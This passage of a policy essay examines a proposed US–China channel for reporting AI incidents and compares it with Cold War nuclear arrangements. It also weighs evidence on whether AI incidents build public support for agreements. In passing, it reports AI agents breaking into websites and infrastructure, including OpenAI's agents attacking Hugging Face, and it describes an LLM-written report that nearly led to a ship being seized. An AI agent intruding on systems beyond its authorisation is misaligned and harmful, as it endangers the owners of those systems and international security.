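Third countries get nothing from the arrangement. If an American AI agent broke into another Australian website, the United States might conceivably tell China without having any duty to tell Australia. The 1986 negotiators avoided this problem by routing every report through the IAEA. No comparable agency exists for AI, and the two governments would probably not want one to read their messages.

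The lack of a shared vocabulary might be the easiest gap to fill. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with narrowly defined risks that experts on both sides can treat as technical problems. It would leave red lines and limits on releasing models until later, and keep export controls out of the talks entirely. The aim is to keep AI safety from being treated as a national security issue. This may be hard, since officials who discuss how a dangerous model behaves will soon want to know what chips it ran on.

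### The case for the centres of 1987

Supporters of the channel often prefer a different Cold War model, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to set up one in Washington and one in Moscow, and both opened the following spring. Staff at the two centres exchange written messages around the clock over dedicated links. They began with notices of missile launches and later handled the reports that arms control treaties required.

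The centres suit two rivals better than the convention does in several ways. They need no international agency or agreement among dozens of governments. They use fixed formats, so officials do not have to compose an explanation during a crisis. They also carry routine messages every day, which lets the staff at each end get used to dealing with each other. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" in their paper's title. A line that officials open only in an emergency may fail when they need it. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

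Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sees merit in the model. She thinks a short, formatted message would force governments to work out technical questions they have so far avoided. She also describes an accident that would justify the effort, in which AI agents break into a rival's critical infrastructure or military systems connected to its nuclear forces, and the rival mistakes this for an attack.

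Al-Sayed's main objection is that the centres report what governments themselves do. A government knows when it is about to launch a missile, but it may not know what a private company's AI agents have done, and American companies face only light reporting rules. Several of the 2026 incidents became known because the companies reported them voluntarily. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel between governments is pointless unless each government also regulates its own developers, and she fears that the channel could distract from the companies' responsibility.

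The centres have already carried messages about software. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but it was an accusation rather than a report of an accident, and it did not improve relations.

### The ship in the Middle East

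A military mistake in the spring of 2026 came closer to causing a confrontation than any of that summer's intrusions. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes the mistake, relying on a CNN report of 18 September. An analyst at US Special Operations Command, which directs elite military units, used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force but did not go ahead.

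Biddle's headline claim that AI almost started a war goes further than the evidence. A forced boarding would have been a serious incident, but such incidents often do not lead to war. In a similar case in 1993, which did not involve AI, American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials and writers still cite the case as proof of American arrogance. A boarding in 2026 would probably have added to that resentment rather than led to cooperation.

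The 2026 scare does not resemble fallout much. Someone in the country that used the AI believed a false report, and the danger to China came from what American forces might do next, not from a machine failing abroad. China could not have detected the mistake, and the public learned of it from journalists.

It is also hard to find any effect on diplomacy. CNN's report appeared a week before the presidents announced the incident channel, but neither government publicly connected the two, and the first agreement to hold a dialogue was already four months old. Beijing does not seem to have complained publicly about it either. Biddle objects that almost nobody reacted, because people were too busy worrying about AI acting by itself. The incident channel may not cover such a case, since Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's models, and it is not clear that a model misleading its own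 user is a reportable incident.

### Would an incident win support for an agreement?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether news of an AI incident makes people favour an agreement with a rival. The nearest evidence concerns opinion on AI's dangers in general. In three experiments with more than 10,000 participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) showed people headlines about either catastrophic or immediate risks from AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. But worry can lead people to support either a treaty or racing to stay ahead of the rival.

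Surveys find plenty of support for caution. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64 per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The poll was taken before the incidents of 2026, and its question was about the technology rather than China. People might answer differently if told that a rival would keep developing it.

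Research on cyberattacks gives more reason for concern. In a 2022 study in the *British Journal of Political Science*, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed participants in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated television reports of cyberattacks on infrastructure. Reports of deadly attacks raised support for military retaliation, largely by making viewers angry, while reports of attacks that killed nobody had much less effect. The participants knew the attacks were deliberate. The OpenAI incidents were unintended and killed nobody, so they would probably provoke less anger, but perhaps also less demand for any response.

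An experiment could test whether people respond with cooperation or blame by describing the same incident to all participants but varying whether the developer is American or Chinese, and whether investigators are sure that it was an accident. Participants would say whether they favour joint safety rules, sanctions or faster development at home. If support for joint rules rose only when the developer came from an allied country, an "AI Chernobyl" would be a poor basis for agreement between Washington and Beijing.

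### Incidents, warnings and trade

The steps taken in 2026 have at least three possible causes, and the order of events helps to tell these causes apart. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so neither that attack nor anything revealed after it can have led to the agreement. The idea of talks was also older than the Beijing meeting, since American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

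The first session of the US–China AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, alongside discussions of tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials meeting in New York before the summit had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the plans in November.

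In the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the American side and approached AI as a security problem. China saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with talks on climate. By moving AI into the trade talks, the Trump administration came closer to the Chinese approach. Finance officials may be less inclined than security officials to treat every weakness as a secret. They also know less about AI, and they are used to trading one concession for another.

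The incidents probably had more influence on the reporting channel than on the talks between the governments. The foreign ministry's account of the May agreement mentions the talks but not a channel for reporting incidents, which appeared in September after a summer of break-ins. By then, the companies were also asking for something similar. ABC News reported that OpenAI called in the week of the summit for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share concerns about threats. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) credited fears of catastrophe with putting AI at the top of the agenda.

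The warnings are hard to separate from the incidents, because Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. The presidents may have heard about the incidents mainly from worried executives and researchers, so sceptical officials can dismiss the danger as a company's sales pitch or an employee's panic. They could not dismiss fallout that way in 1986, because governments had their own radiation measurements and their own contaminated milk.

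Trade talks would probably have produced some kind of AI dialogue even without any incidents, and the incidents and warnings probably turned part of it towards reporting accidents. The evidence for that effect is mostly timing. It is also unclear whether China felt threatened, since the known victims of the 2026 incidents were mainly American companies and Australian agencies. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because each values AI for global competition.

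The AI talks depend on trade diplomacy, so they could also end if the trade truce collapsed, whatever either country's models had done. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, though BigGo Finance reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. The 1986 conventions, by contrast, had a permanent home in the IAEA and stayed in force through later quarrels between Moscow and the West. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least name the officials who will answer the line.
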